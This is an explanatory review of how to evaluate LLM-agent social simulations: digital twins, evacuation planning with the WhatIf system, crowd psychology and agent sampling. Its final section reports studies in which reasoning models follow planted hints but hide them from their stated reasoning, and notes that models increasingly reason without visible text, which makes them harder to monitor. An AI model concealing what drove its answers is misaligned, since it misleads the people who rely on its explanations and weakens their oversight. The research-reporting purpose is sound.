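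Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tried replacing 20% of the LLM agents with players who chose at random, because some of the people in the original experiment may have played that way. On the fixed grid, the correlation with the human curve rose to 0.69 and the correlation of round-to-round changes to 0.47. The error after a cooperative move fell from 40 points to 26. On the reshuffled grid, the Wasserstein distance fell from 13.6 points to 9.5.

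Some of this improvement is automatic. Random players cooperate half the time, so on the fixed grid they would raise the average from 29% to 33% and the standard deviation from 7 points to about 11, even if the LLM agents ignored them. The researchers also chose the 20% figure after trying several, partly because it improved the match with the curve. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the change made the distribution of individual cooperation rates slightly less like the human one. After a defection on the fixed grid, the slope still had the wrong sign, so adding noise can widen a population's spread without making its members respond as people do.

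### Twins of particular people

The Prisoner's Dilemma study examined whether a population contains a realistic mixture of individuals. A *digital twin* has the harder job of answering as one particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins by giving an LLM each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

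The study measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between person and twin, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The study also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do too.

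| What the LLM received | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No LLM: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only two points above the 73% the LLM reached with no information about the individuals. Both figures are high because an answer near the middle of the scale is rarely very wrong. The correlation of 0.2 is more informative, since it means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. An earlier project that built twins from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements that most people agree with.

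The twins also varied less than people did, and their averages were not especially accurate. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why accurate averages wouldn't have been enough. If someone shuffled a set of perfect answers among the respondents, the average, the spread and any difference between experimental groups could all stay the same, but a researcher would learn nothing about a person from the answer assigned to them. Twins can also get the average wrong but rank people correctly. If every twin answers one point too high, for example, a researcher can question some of the people, measure the error and subtract it. The number of people needed then depends on the correlation between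 the twins' answers and the people's own. For estimating an average, a correlation of 0.2 reduces that number by at most 4%, from 100 people to 96.

Shuffling answers among people doesn't change a survey total, but it can badly distort a simulation in which those people interact. Suppose the cautious people in a population are those who normally meet 20 people a day. If a simulation assigns their caution to the same number of people who meet only two, the share of cautious people will still be right, but the epidemic will be much too large.

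### Where to draw the boundary

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, think that researchers should accept the lack of variety in LLM agents and limit their claims to suit. They trace the lack of variety to training, which rewards an LLM for predicting common expressions and so draws it towards an "average persona". They consider qualitative claims about the collective the safest kind when the agents match people's average behaviour but vary too little. In that case, they advise caution about exact proportions and more caution about the path of any single agent. If the average is wrong too, they doubt that researchers can learn much about people from the simulation.

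In one example, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Like people, LLM agents favoured 33, 50 and 66, but they chose other numbers much less often than people did. The simulation therefore reproduced where people's guesses cluster but not the share of players who guess something else.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 prominent simulation papers. Fourteen compared their results with some form of human evidence, and all fourteen checked averages. Nine checked the spread, and seven of them found it narrower than among people. Nine of the 21 papers studied questions where variety should matter a great deal, but only four of those checked both the average and the spread.

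The proposed boundary is weak because a collective pattern can depend on variety even when the claim about it is qualitative. A version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows this. In it, 100 people hear an alarm, and each leaves once a certain number of others have left. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person leaves, the second follows, and eventually everyone has left. If the crowd is replaced with 100 identical agents whose threshold is 50, close to the original average of 49.5, nobody leaves. Wu and colleagues recognise that tipping points of this kind need realistic variety. Before relying on a qualitative pattern, an evaluator should therefore artificially widen the spread of behaviour and check whether the pattern still appears.

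In *Mind the Gaps*, Dahiya (2026) argues that simulations can predict what an unobserved population will do only if they predict individuals well enough across a representative sample. Dahiya, who works for Semilattice, a company that sells simulated audiences, describes 400 specialised models representing merchants who take card payments. The typical model scored 0.775 on the accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues used, but this isn't comparable with 0.748 because the questions were different and an LLM had extracted them from the merchants' own writing. As Dahiya acknowledges, a system can also score well on this measure while making everyone too similar. And because the merchants answered separately, even perfect scores wouldn't show how they would behave as a group.

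Which view is right depends on the claim. One run with credible steps is enough to show that something can happen, so neither a realistic spread nor accurate twins are necessary for that. But a population of average people is poorly suited to finding rare events, so the absence of a disaster in the simulation is little reassurance.

Wu and colleagues rightly place frequencies beyond their boundary. The share of evacuations that end in a jam can depend on how many people behave unusually, so the simulation needs the right distribution of behaviour, although it usually doesn't need to reproduce which real person behaves in which way.

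A collective match is least sufficient when a simulation is used for explanation. Wu and colleagues see explaining social patterns as the main purpose of simulation, and they value collective patterns for that purpose. But the growth rule reproduced half the trout patterns, and the LLM players reproduced the fall in cooperation while responding to their neighbours differently from humans. To support an explanation, an evaluator has to compare response functions with data. This doesn't require accurate twins of individuals; Railsback and Harvey, for example, never predicted where any particular trout would go.

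The same holds for comparing interventions, though the response functions mainly need to be right in the situations the interventions change. Twins become useful when an intervention targets particular people, such as those with the most contacts, because the outcome then depends on who responds.

Dahiya's position applies least well to forecasts. GABLE forecast French admissions well for a few weeks, even though its averaging discarded the individuals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also accept that aggregate agreement may be informative for a limited forecast under conditions close to those of the test. Their results suggest that the conditions must be very close, since changing from fixed to new neighbours moved the LLM agents' average on the uneven network from 9 points too low to 4 points too high.

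## Inspecting individual agents: what emergency planners learned

Comparing agents' responses with people's requires data on people. Nobody has a record of 12,000 people fleeing from a gunman at a graduation ceremony, but emergency planners still have to prepare for it. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) gave a university's planning team a simulation of such a crowd and studied how the team used it. The planners could see totals for the whole crowd, but they reasoned mostly from individual agents.

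The simulation has 12,278 agents representing people at an outdoor ceremony in a stadium. An LLM (GPT-4.1 nano) chooses each agent's destination, gives a reason and sometimes writes a message to the agent's family or friends. Ordinary code moves the agents, spreads the fire or other threat and calculates who gets hurt. To save time, the program calls the LLM only when an agent's circumstances change, for example when a threat comes near. Most rounds take about a second to compute and represent two or three seconds of simulated time. Planners can add police, exits, obstacles, threats and coordinators (staff who direct people to exits), or rewrite the public announcement. They can also go back to an earlier moment and try a different plan.

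Five professionals from the same team took part, with between 3 and 18 years of experience. Each did a 30-minute guided tornado exercise and then spent 45 minutes alone planning for an active shooter. Three of them then compared results and worked on the shooter scenario together for 40 minutes. In the individual sessions, the five created 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them. The software logged 32 agent inspections and 3 agent interviews in these sessions, and the group inspected more.

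The group's run had the fewest deaths and the most efficient evacuation, but the three had already practised on the same scenario, so this doesn't show that the software improved anyone's planning. Li and colleagues also didn't include a comparison condition, such as a team working with only a map and a discussion, and they acknowledge that they can't say which benefits came from their system.

### From a surprising total to single agents

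When a result surprised the planners, they usually looked for the agents behind it. One compared this to watching a team's plays to learn why it lost, which the score alone can't show. A report on each run shows how many people were evacuated, how much each exit was used and where the crowd got stuck. With the report, a planner can find a crowded spot on the map and click on an agent there to see its character, its latest reason for moving and its group's messages. The planner can also question the agent, which answers in character. Three of the planners then went back to an earlier moment and tried a different plan.

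One planner saw agents running towards the gunman and interviewed them. She learned that an agent was trying to find a friend, which she wouldn't have done herself but could understand. Another planner was frustrated when agents ignored his announcement and kept heading for an exit near a fire. He came to think he had wrongly assumed he knew where people would go. He may be right, but an LLM that gives too little weight to announcements would produce the same scene. The simulation raised the good question of whether people obey such announcements, but only evidence from real evacuations can answer it.

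When a planner goes back and changes one thing, the two versions start from the same moment but could still differ by chance alone. The planner should first continue several times from that moment without changing anything.

### One accessible exit

The most useful discovery came when a planner noticed agents with mobility difficulties crossing the entire stadium to reach an exit with a ramp. Under some conditions, only one accessible exit was available, so people with mobility difficulties might have to cross open ground during a shooting. The team hadn't raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises, and it moved from discussing evacuation routes to discussing the stadium's infrastructure.

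This finding hardly depends on the LLM. People who need a ramp have to go where the ramp is, whatever they are thinking, and anyone can find it on a plan of the stadium. The planners should check the plan, because they also noticed that the model left out underground tunnels and some entrances that could serve as emergency exits. One of these might offer a shorter route without steps.

The planners had themselves contributed to the discovery. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe how the same team helped develop the simulation over 16 months. In an early version, all the agents moved at the same speed, and a team member asked about people who would need an exit with a ramp. The researchers then added agents with mobility difficulties. So someone on the team already knew that ramps mattered, and the later simulation showed them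 how far some people would have to go to reach one.

The case doesn't show how likely anyone is to cross the field during a shooting, or to be shot doing so. The number of deaths in the simulation depends on coded assumptions that no agent has access to. Li and colleagues list these assumptions in detail. They found no good public source for how long a gunman takes to reload under stress or how much nearby police disrupt the shooting, and the probability of a stampede is an adjustable setting rather than a measured frequency.

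Li and colleagues think inspection served mainly to construct evidence, not to validate the model. Planners used individual agents to build arguments, find unusual cases and explain their findings to others. The researchers don't intend the system to produce calibrated forecasts or final recommendations, and they leave structured validation to future work. This use of inspection is enough in the case of the accessible exit, because it led planners to a fact about the stadium that they could check.

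Other cases could mislead people. Li and colleagues also report that stories about particular agents would persuade an organisation more than statistics would. The story of the agent who ran towards a gunman to find a friend is equally moving whether one agent did it or a thousand did, so a planner who tells it should also say how many did.

### Orderly groups during a shooting

In the shooter scenario, agents gathered in orderly formations instead of scattering. One planner said this was unlike real panic. She interviewed some of the agents and found they were trying to agree within their groups before moving. Li and colleagues treat this as the simulation's most obvious failure.

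She had found the right cause. An agent's explanation needn't be the true cause of its action, but here the program's design supports it. The program makes agents who belong to a group discuss where to go. If they haven't agreed after three rounds, it imposes a destination based on their earlier votes or sends them to the nearest exit. Families conferred during the shooting because of a programmer's rule, not the LLM's output. She couldn't have learned this from the interviews alone, since an agent instructed to confer and one that conferred unprompted could give the same answer.

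The agent who went to find a friend may have been one of the more realistic ones. Drury, Novelli and Stott (2013), in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, describe over 50 years of research as converging on the view that crowds in emergencies usually behave in adaptive and socially structured ways, and often cooperate. They class "mass panic", an irrational fear that spreads through a crowd and makes people flee without restraint, as a myth. People also often respond too slowly, because they underestimate the danger or look for more information before leaving. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of this research, describes how existing relationships lead people to stay with those they know and help them, even at risk to themselves.

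In *Nature and determinants of social actions during a mass shooting*, Dezecache, Martin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 survivors of the attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in November 2015, which killed 90 people. They collected 426 episodes in which one person's action affected another, and classed 290 as supportive and 121 as unsupportive. People held hands with strangers, made tourniquets from their clothes and told others to run while a gunman was reloading. In one dressing room, survivors voted on who should speak to the police and on whether to open the door and windows. But 28 of the 32 survivors also described people using force, such as pushing and trampling others to reach an exit.

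These counts depend on what people remembered and chose to tell, so they don't show that helping was more common than pushing. The survivors were volunteers from victims' associations and made up about 2% of the audience. Their accounts still show that groups can deliberate during a shooting, at least behind a closed door. Reported actions were more likely to be supportive when people couldn't escape. The odds of a supportive action were about a third lower under fire, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no difference.

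People also run when they can see danger. In *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, an analysis of videos of real incidents, the odds of running were about six times as high when people could perceive a threat. When an alarm sounded, the odds of running were about a sixth as high, and the odds of filming were 3.4 times as high. Running from a visible gunman is a sensible response, so a realistic simulation can include a lot of running without any panic.

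The planner was therefore probably right that people who can see a gunman and have an open exit wouldn't stop to reach a consensus. If she expected the whole crowd to act irrationally, the research contradicts her. A sensible correction would let agents under fire skip the discussion, while trapped or hidden agents could still confer. Making every agent panic would probably make the simulation less realistic, even if planners found it more convincing.

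### Testing the experts' judgement

Emergency professionals don't all share the researchers' view of crowds. Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in Britain, including 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals and 120 football stewards. On average, the police and safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed that crowds panic, while the stewards and the public agreed. Every group agreed that emotion and instinct overcome rational thought in emergency crowds. Having been through a mass emergency didn't seem to change these beliefs. Among the 183 people who said whether they had, those with and without that experience didn't differ on any measure.

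According to The Psychologist, the survey measured some beliefs with a single question, and the answers may not match what professionals would do in a real emergency. In *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026) reviewed 21 sources, 13 of them theoretical, and found that only Drury and colleagues' survey tested how these beliefs relate to preferred responses. The other evidence, mostly from qualitative studies, suggests that officials who fear panic may delay warnings or withhold information that people need to escape.

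Tavori and colleagues also warn that exercises based on a myth reinforce it. A simulation could do the same if developers keep adjusting agents until planners find them realistic, because they may build the planners' misconceptions into the model and then use it to train others. This is a practical risk, since the university team had already used recordings of an earlier version to train coordinators.

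An evaluator can test planners' sense of realism before relying on it, for example by showing them the first minute of recordings from real evacuations, asking what the crowd did next and scoring their answers. A planner who does well on routine evacuations may still do badly on shootings, so the recordings should resemble the simulated emergency as closely as possible.

### Checking the simulation against a real crowd

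The earlier design study included a comparison with a real crowd. The first version of its simulation had 100 agents that spread misinformation online after a lockdown notice. The planners doubted its usefulness because they had no way to check it. They couldn't easily obtain social media data from past emergencies, and some important conversations would be in private channels. The researchers and planners turned to the graduation ceremony partly because it happens every year and they could watch it.

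In May 2025, the researchers filmed the crowd leaving the real ceremony. More than half the people there were graduates' relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating as graduates went to find them. The simulation at that point had 3,000 agents and no families. Reading the agents' reasons would have been a poor way to find this error, because none of the agents represented family members. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including families who tried to reunite.

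In June, three planners judged that the new version matched their experience of a normal ceremony. It showed congestion on the same parts of the track as a photograph of the real event, and one planner said it reproduced the usual exit time of about 20 minutes. This is useful evidence, but the researchers had added the families after watching the same ceremony they used for the comparison. The following year's ceremony would have been a fairer test. Component tests would also help, since a 20-minute exit could reflect the movement code more than the LLM's choices.

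Li, Das and Shirado found that the simulation's success with the routine exit made planners willing to trust it in emergencies. But the real ceremony involved no emergency, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no chance to observe behaviour under threat.

The team then used the simulation to compare plans for severe weather. Opening an unused exit in the stadium's northwest corner reduced the time it took 80% of agents to leave by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The first result is fairly credible because the exit is close to congestion that the researchers had seen in the real crowd. The second depends on how often people follow a coordinator who points them to a different exit. The program's 50% probability for this was an assumption, so the researchers would need to vary it before concluding that the coordinators' positions hardly matter. The university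 began reviewing whether it could open the exit. It also adopted revised guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different emergencies, but the study didn't test whether these changes made anyone safer.

### Choosing which agents to read

The planners who used WhatIf inspected agents that caught their attention. This is a good way to find problems but a poor way to find out how common they are. It also depends on the planners' sense of what looks odd.

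Suppose instead that an evaluator had picked 32 agents at random from one run and found that none of them had misunderstood the announcement. If a share $p$ of the crowd had misunderstood it, the chance of missing them all would be $(1-p)^{32}$. The largest share that is still compatible with the sample, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 0.089$$

Up to 8.9% of the crowd, or about 1,100 agents, could therefore have misunderstood the announcement. If 1% had, a random sample of 32 would miss them all about 72% of the time. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 agents, and ruling out a misunderstanding shared by a dozen agents would take a sample of about 2,700.

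The calculation also assumes that each agent provides separate information. Members of a family discuss their plans and often go to the same place, so 32 agents from eight families of four may provide little more information than eight agents. If each family acts as one, the limit rises to 31% of families. Drawing the agents from 32 different groups is better. Even then, the sample describes only one run, and the crowd might behave differently in the next.

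The program saves every agent's position, decisions and messages after each round, so an evaluator can answer some questions without sampling, for example by counting how many agents crossed the field. Sampling is useful when someone has to read the text to judge it, and the right kind of sample depends on the question.

| Sample | How to choose agents | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
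| Random | Give every agent the same chance | Estimating how common something is | Often misses small groups |
| Stratified | Divide the crowd into groups and choose at random within each | Making sure that small but important groups appear | Gives a misleading total unless the evaluator weights each group by its size |
| Outlier | Rank all the agents on a measure, such as distance walked, and read the extremes | Finding faults and unusual harms | Can't show how common they are |

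The design study's crowd shows why stratified sampling matters. It included 44 students with accessibility needs among about 13,000 agents. A random sample of 32 would have only a 10% chance of including even one of them. An evaluator could instead read 16 of these students and 16 other agents. Suppose that 8 of the 16 students misunderstood the announcement but only 1 of the other 16 agents did. That is 9 out of 32, or 28%, but it would be wrong to apply this figure to the whole crowd. The estimate has to weight each group $h$ by its share of the population:

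$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of agents in the group, $N$ is the number in the crowd, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of the group's sample that misunderstood. The result is 6.4%. This estimate is rough because it rests almost entirely on one agent out of 16, but the sample shows a serious problem among the students that can't be seen in the overall figure.

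Outlier sampling would probably have found the accessible-exit problem even if no planner had spotted it on the map. Agents who crossed the whole stadium would be near the top of a list ranked by distance walked. It would also help to list the agents who left last, those who changed destination most often and those who died. The evaluator should choose these measures before looking at the run, so that the choice doesn't just reflect what looks strange on the screen.

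Outlier sampling can still miss faults that do no harm in a particular run. An agent might misread the announcement and leave quickly by a safe exit anyway. Its route would look normal, but the same mistake could send it towards the gunman in another run. A random sample gives the evaluator some chance of finding that agent.

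## Testing whether an agent's stated reasons explain its action

Even when an evaluator samples LLM agents well, the reasons those agents give may not be the causes of what they did. This problem hardly arises with a coded agent, because the program picks the exit using scores from its formula, and an evaluator who reads the formula can see what caused the choice.

An LLM agent's rationale is generated text, and it isn't guaranteed to reflect what caused the agent's choice. Suppose an agent chooses exit 2 and writes that the queue at exit 1 is too long. The queue may have caused the choice, or the LLM may have favoured exit 2 for some other reason and produced a sentence that often accompanies such a choice.

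A stated reason is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually influenced the choice. A faithful reason can still be a bad one, as when an agent picks an exit because of its name and says so.

### When the agent writes the reason

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, but it may omit other influences. To test how much the answer depends on the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The dependence varied substantially between tasks, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes.

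In simulations, LLM agents often give a rationale in the same reply as the action. The rationale can influence the choice only if it comes first, and even then the LLM may strongly favour one action before writing the rationale.

An interview takes place after the action and uses a new prompt, as when planners using WhatIf questioned agents that had run towards the gunman. The LLM can answer only from the record that the program supplies. In the plaza simulation by Ma and colleagues, the program does not carry forward each agent's reasoning, and a second LLM repeatedly rewrites the agent's memories within a limit of 1,200 characters. If someone interviewed one of these agents, the LLM would have to reconstruct an explanation from this limited record.

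An interview is more useful if it produces a prediction. Suppose an agent says it would have used exit 1 if the queue had been shorter. An evaluator can then return to the saved moment, shorten the queue and see whether the agent uses exit 1.

### Planting a cause

Most evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments in which researchers plant a cause of the LLM's answer. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the LLM switches to that answer. A faithful explanation in these cases should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method with LLMs that are now old. Their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the prompt's worked examples so that the positions of their answers followed a pattern. The LLMs followed the hints but didn't mention them in their explanations.

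In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The study used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The best model acknowledged it 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%, and a model's size predicted little. The kind of hint also mattered:

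| Hint | Share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Labels attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

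This ranking is awkward for crowd simulations because the models were worst at reporting the influence of their own past choices and of other people's opinions, and both influences occur throughout a simulated evacuation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young scored the same answers a second way, by searching for telltale words and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of LLMs. This raised the overall figure to 82.6%, and the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The word search counted any mention of the professor's view, whereas the stricter judge counted only mentions that the reasoning depended on. The models therefore seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often presented their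 answer as based on something else.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since a model that is unsure between two options can change its answer without one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter design that reduces this problem. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

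The test result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 switched answers by where the model mentioned the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the answer that a user would see. It appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Young found a similar gap and interprets it as suppression, but a short answer may omit the hint just because it omits most of the reasoning. In either case, a simulation that saves a one-line rationale and discards the reasoning loses the better evidence.

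Even the full reasoning may become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that this ability improves with better initial training on text, so it will probably keep growing.

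Choosing an exit isn't a hard problem, and an agent could probably do it just as well if its written reasoning were missing or wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that an LLM can't complete without written reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write some. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that unwritten reasoning equivalent to three minutes of human thought might be enough to choose among several visible options.

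An agent's stated reasons are still a good source of hypotheses about why it acted, and most of these hypotheses are easy to test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

### The factor-change test

An agent's stated reason implies a testable prediction. If an agent correctly says that it made a choice because of a queue, shortening the queue should change how often it makes that choice.

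1. Save the whole prompt from the moment of the choice, including the agent's memories. Rerun it unchanged many times and count how often the agent picks each exit.
2. Change only the factor that the agent cited. Rerun the prompt as many times again and compare the frequencies.
3. Restore that factor, change one that the agent did not cite, and compare again.

The LLM should write new reasoning in every rerun. If the evaluator removes a long queue from the scenario but keeps the old reasoning, that reasoning will still mention the queue.

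In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an old LLM, 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing factors such as skills and age but never gender. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the LLM would still have preferred the 26-year-old. Instead it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation cited the experience that comes with age.

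The same test works for an agent's choice of exit. In an example with invented numbers, an agent stands 10 metres from exit 1, where 40 people are queuing, and 30 metres from exit 2, where 5 are queuing. The agent, which entered the building by exit 2, heads for that exit and writes that the queue at exit 1 is too long. The evaluator runs four versions of the scene 200 times each.

| Exit by which the agent entered | Queue at exit 1 | Runs in which it chose exit 2 |
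| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit 2 | 40 people | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Exit 2 | 5 people | 142 of 200 (71%) |
| Exit 1 | 40 people | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Exit 1 | 5 people | 16 of 200 (8%) |

For two versions with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ runs each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The agent cited the queue, but shortening it lowers the share that choose exit 2 by 7 percentage points (interval −1.5 to 15.5), so the queue may have had a modest effect or none. Changing the exit by which the agent entered, a factor it didn't mention, lowers the share by 46 points (interval 37 to 55). A fire authority that believed the agent's stated reason might pay to shorten the queue and find that agents like this one still went to exit 2.

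The bottom two rows show that the queue does matter to an agent that entered by exit 1, for which shortening the queue lowers the share by 24 points (17 to 31). It matters much less to agents that know exit 2. *LIBERTy* (2026) separates a factor's effect on one decision from its average effect over many. A rationale concerns one decision, so the evaluator should test it in that agent's situation. A claim about what influences the crowd requires the average effect over the situations its members face.

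The agent chose exit 1 in 44 of the 200 unchanged runs, and it would no doubt have given a reason for that too, such as the shorter walk. Neither reason can explain why identical prompts led to different exits, because the random draw caused that difference; a reason can explain at most why a choice was likely.

Small effects take many runs to detect. Narrowing the first interval to 5 points either side would take about 580 runs of each version. If a prompt contains 20 facts that the agent didn't cite and none of them matters, testing each one at the 95% level will produce one false alarm on average. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test for any fact that appears to matter.

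Changing only one fact in a prompt can also be difficult. If the prompt describes people pushing towards exit 1, a queue of 5 there would contradict that description. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when factors are related like this. Rewording the prompt without changing any facts is a useful control, because wording alone can shift an agent's choices, and sometimes those of a whole population.

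### Scoring many factors together

Matton and colleagues turned the test into a score. For each factor $C$ in a question $x$, they calculate its causal effect,

$$CE(x, C) = \text{average over } c' \text{ of } D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the LLM's answers to the original question, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the factor's value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The second measure is how often the LLM's explanations cite the factor as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the factors in the question. It is close to 1 if the explanations cite influential factors often and other factors rarely.

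One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Without the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made GPT-4o cautious, but it attributed its caution to the ambiguity of the question. Its score on this question was −0.34, but with only three factors the 90% interval ran from −0.92 to 0.28.

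That uncertainty is a good reason to look at the individual factors as well as the score. Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.56, but GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, which may be the worse fault. The hidden caution also matters for stand-in agents, because it could make them indecisive where people would act.

### Building the reasons in

In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to judging simulated people by whether their answers sound plausible. They propose a benchmark, RECAP ("reconstructing causal paths"), that would test how an agent's beliefs lead to its conclusion. It starts with interviews in which real people explain their views. An LLM turns each explanation into a graph whose arrows show what the person thinks influences what. An agent would do well if its graph resembled the human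 ones, its beliefs were consistent with each other, and it revised them sensibly when an assumption changed.

In their example about surveillance cameras, a person thinks openness about how the authorities use the data reduces worries about privacy. The researchers set openness to "high" in this person's graph and recalculate. The probability that the person worries about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. An evaluator could ask the person whether better information about the data would change their mind, and compare the answer with the recalculated probabilities.

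RECAP is a proposal without test results, and what it could show depends on how the agent uses the graph. If an LLM makes the decision and the graph only summarises its explanation, the graph may be as unfaithful as the text. Li, Wu and colleagues also propose agents that calculate their conclusions from the graph. These agents' reasons would be faithful by construction, like a coded agent's, but the agents could only use connections that someone had put into the graph. The translation from speech to graph also needs checking. When one person answers that surveillance reduces crime by aiding investigations "with more transparency", the resulting chain of causes starts with transparency and omits surveillance.

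Li, Wu and colleagues consider the objection that agents may be realistic when they invent reasons after the fact, because people do this too. They reply that human justifications still draw on memories, values and beliefs about causes. Even if the objection is right, it would only show that the agent imitates how people talk. An evaluator still can't rely on the agent's stated reasons to learn why it chose exit 2.

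*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) instead builds its graphs from experiments on the LLM. It alters one concept in a text at a time, keeps the rest as stable as possible and records how the LLM's decision changes, much as the factor-change test does.

### Recording what each agent knew

In Ma and colleagues' simulation, an evaluator can establish what an agent had seen without asking it. The program keeps a private map for each of the 11 agents in a run, showing the ground that agent has seen, and lets the agent walk only across ground on its map. If an agent claims it avoided an exit because of the crowd there, but the exit had never been in view, the explanation is false.

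The records also show when a stated judgement comes from the prompt. After seeing the attacker or a casualty, agents labelled the situation dangerous 99.6% of the time. The prompt required that label, so Ma and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of obedience to the prompt. Another agent kept walking to the south gate although its notes recorded that the gate was closed, so ignorance of the closure can't explain its route. It was apparently checking whether the gate would open.

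Across 64 runs, 460 of the 514 agents that knew of a usable exit escaped (89.5%), compared with 2 of the 190 that knew of none (1.05%). The escape rate was 95.7% among agents that knew of two usable exits and 64.3% among those that knew of one. For 58 agents, the only information from others concerned a closed gate, and none of them escaped.

These are associations, and the design exaggerates them. An agent can choose a destination only on ground it has seen, so one that has never seen an exit can hardly head for it. Agents that started near an exit had a shorter distance to travel and were more likely to see it, and agents that survived longer had more time to find one. To measure how knowing an exit's location itself affects survival, an evaluator could run a factor-change test that adds an exit to the maps of randomly chosen agents at the start and compares their survival with that of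 the others.

### From one choice to the total

The plaza records also show that any one agent's reason can explain only a little of a collective result. Shouts of alarm spread widely through the crowd, but information about exits did not. On average, only about two agents per run passed any on, and the agents they told never passed it further. Suppose an agent runs to a closing gate because it knows no other way out. Its reason is faithful, but it doesn't explain why nobody who had seen an open exit told the agent about it. Across the crowd, that failure helps determine how many die.

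Even a stated reason that faithfully explains an agent's action can be misleading about the result for the crowd. When the crowd in the two-exit hall splits evenly, the queue at the wide exit clears in half the time of the other. Someone at the back of the slow queue can save nearly half the wait by switching, not counting the walk, and a factor-change test would confirm that the shorter wait caused the move. But if everyone in the slow queue moves for the same reason, the narrow exit goes unused and the hall takes at least as long to clear as before.

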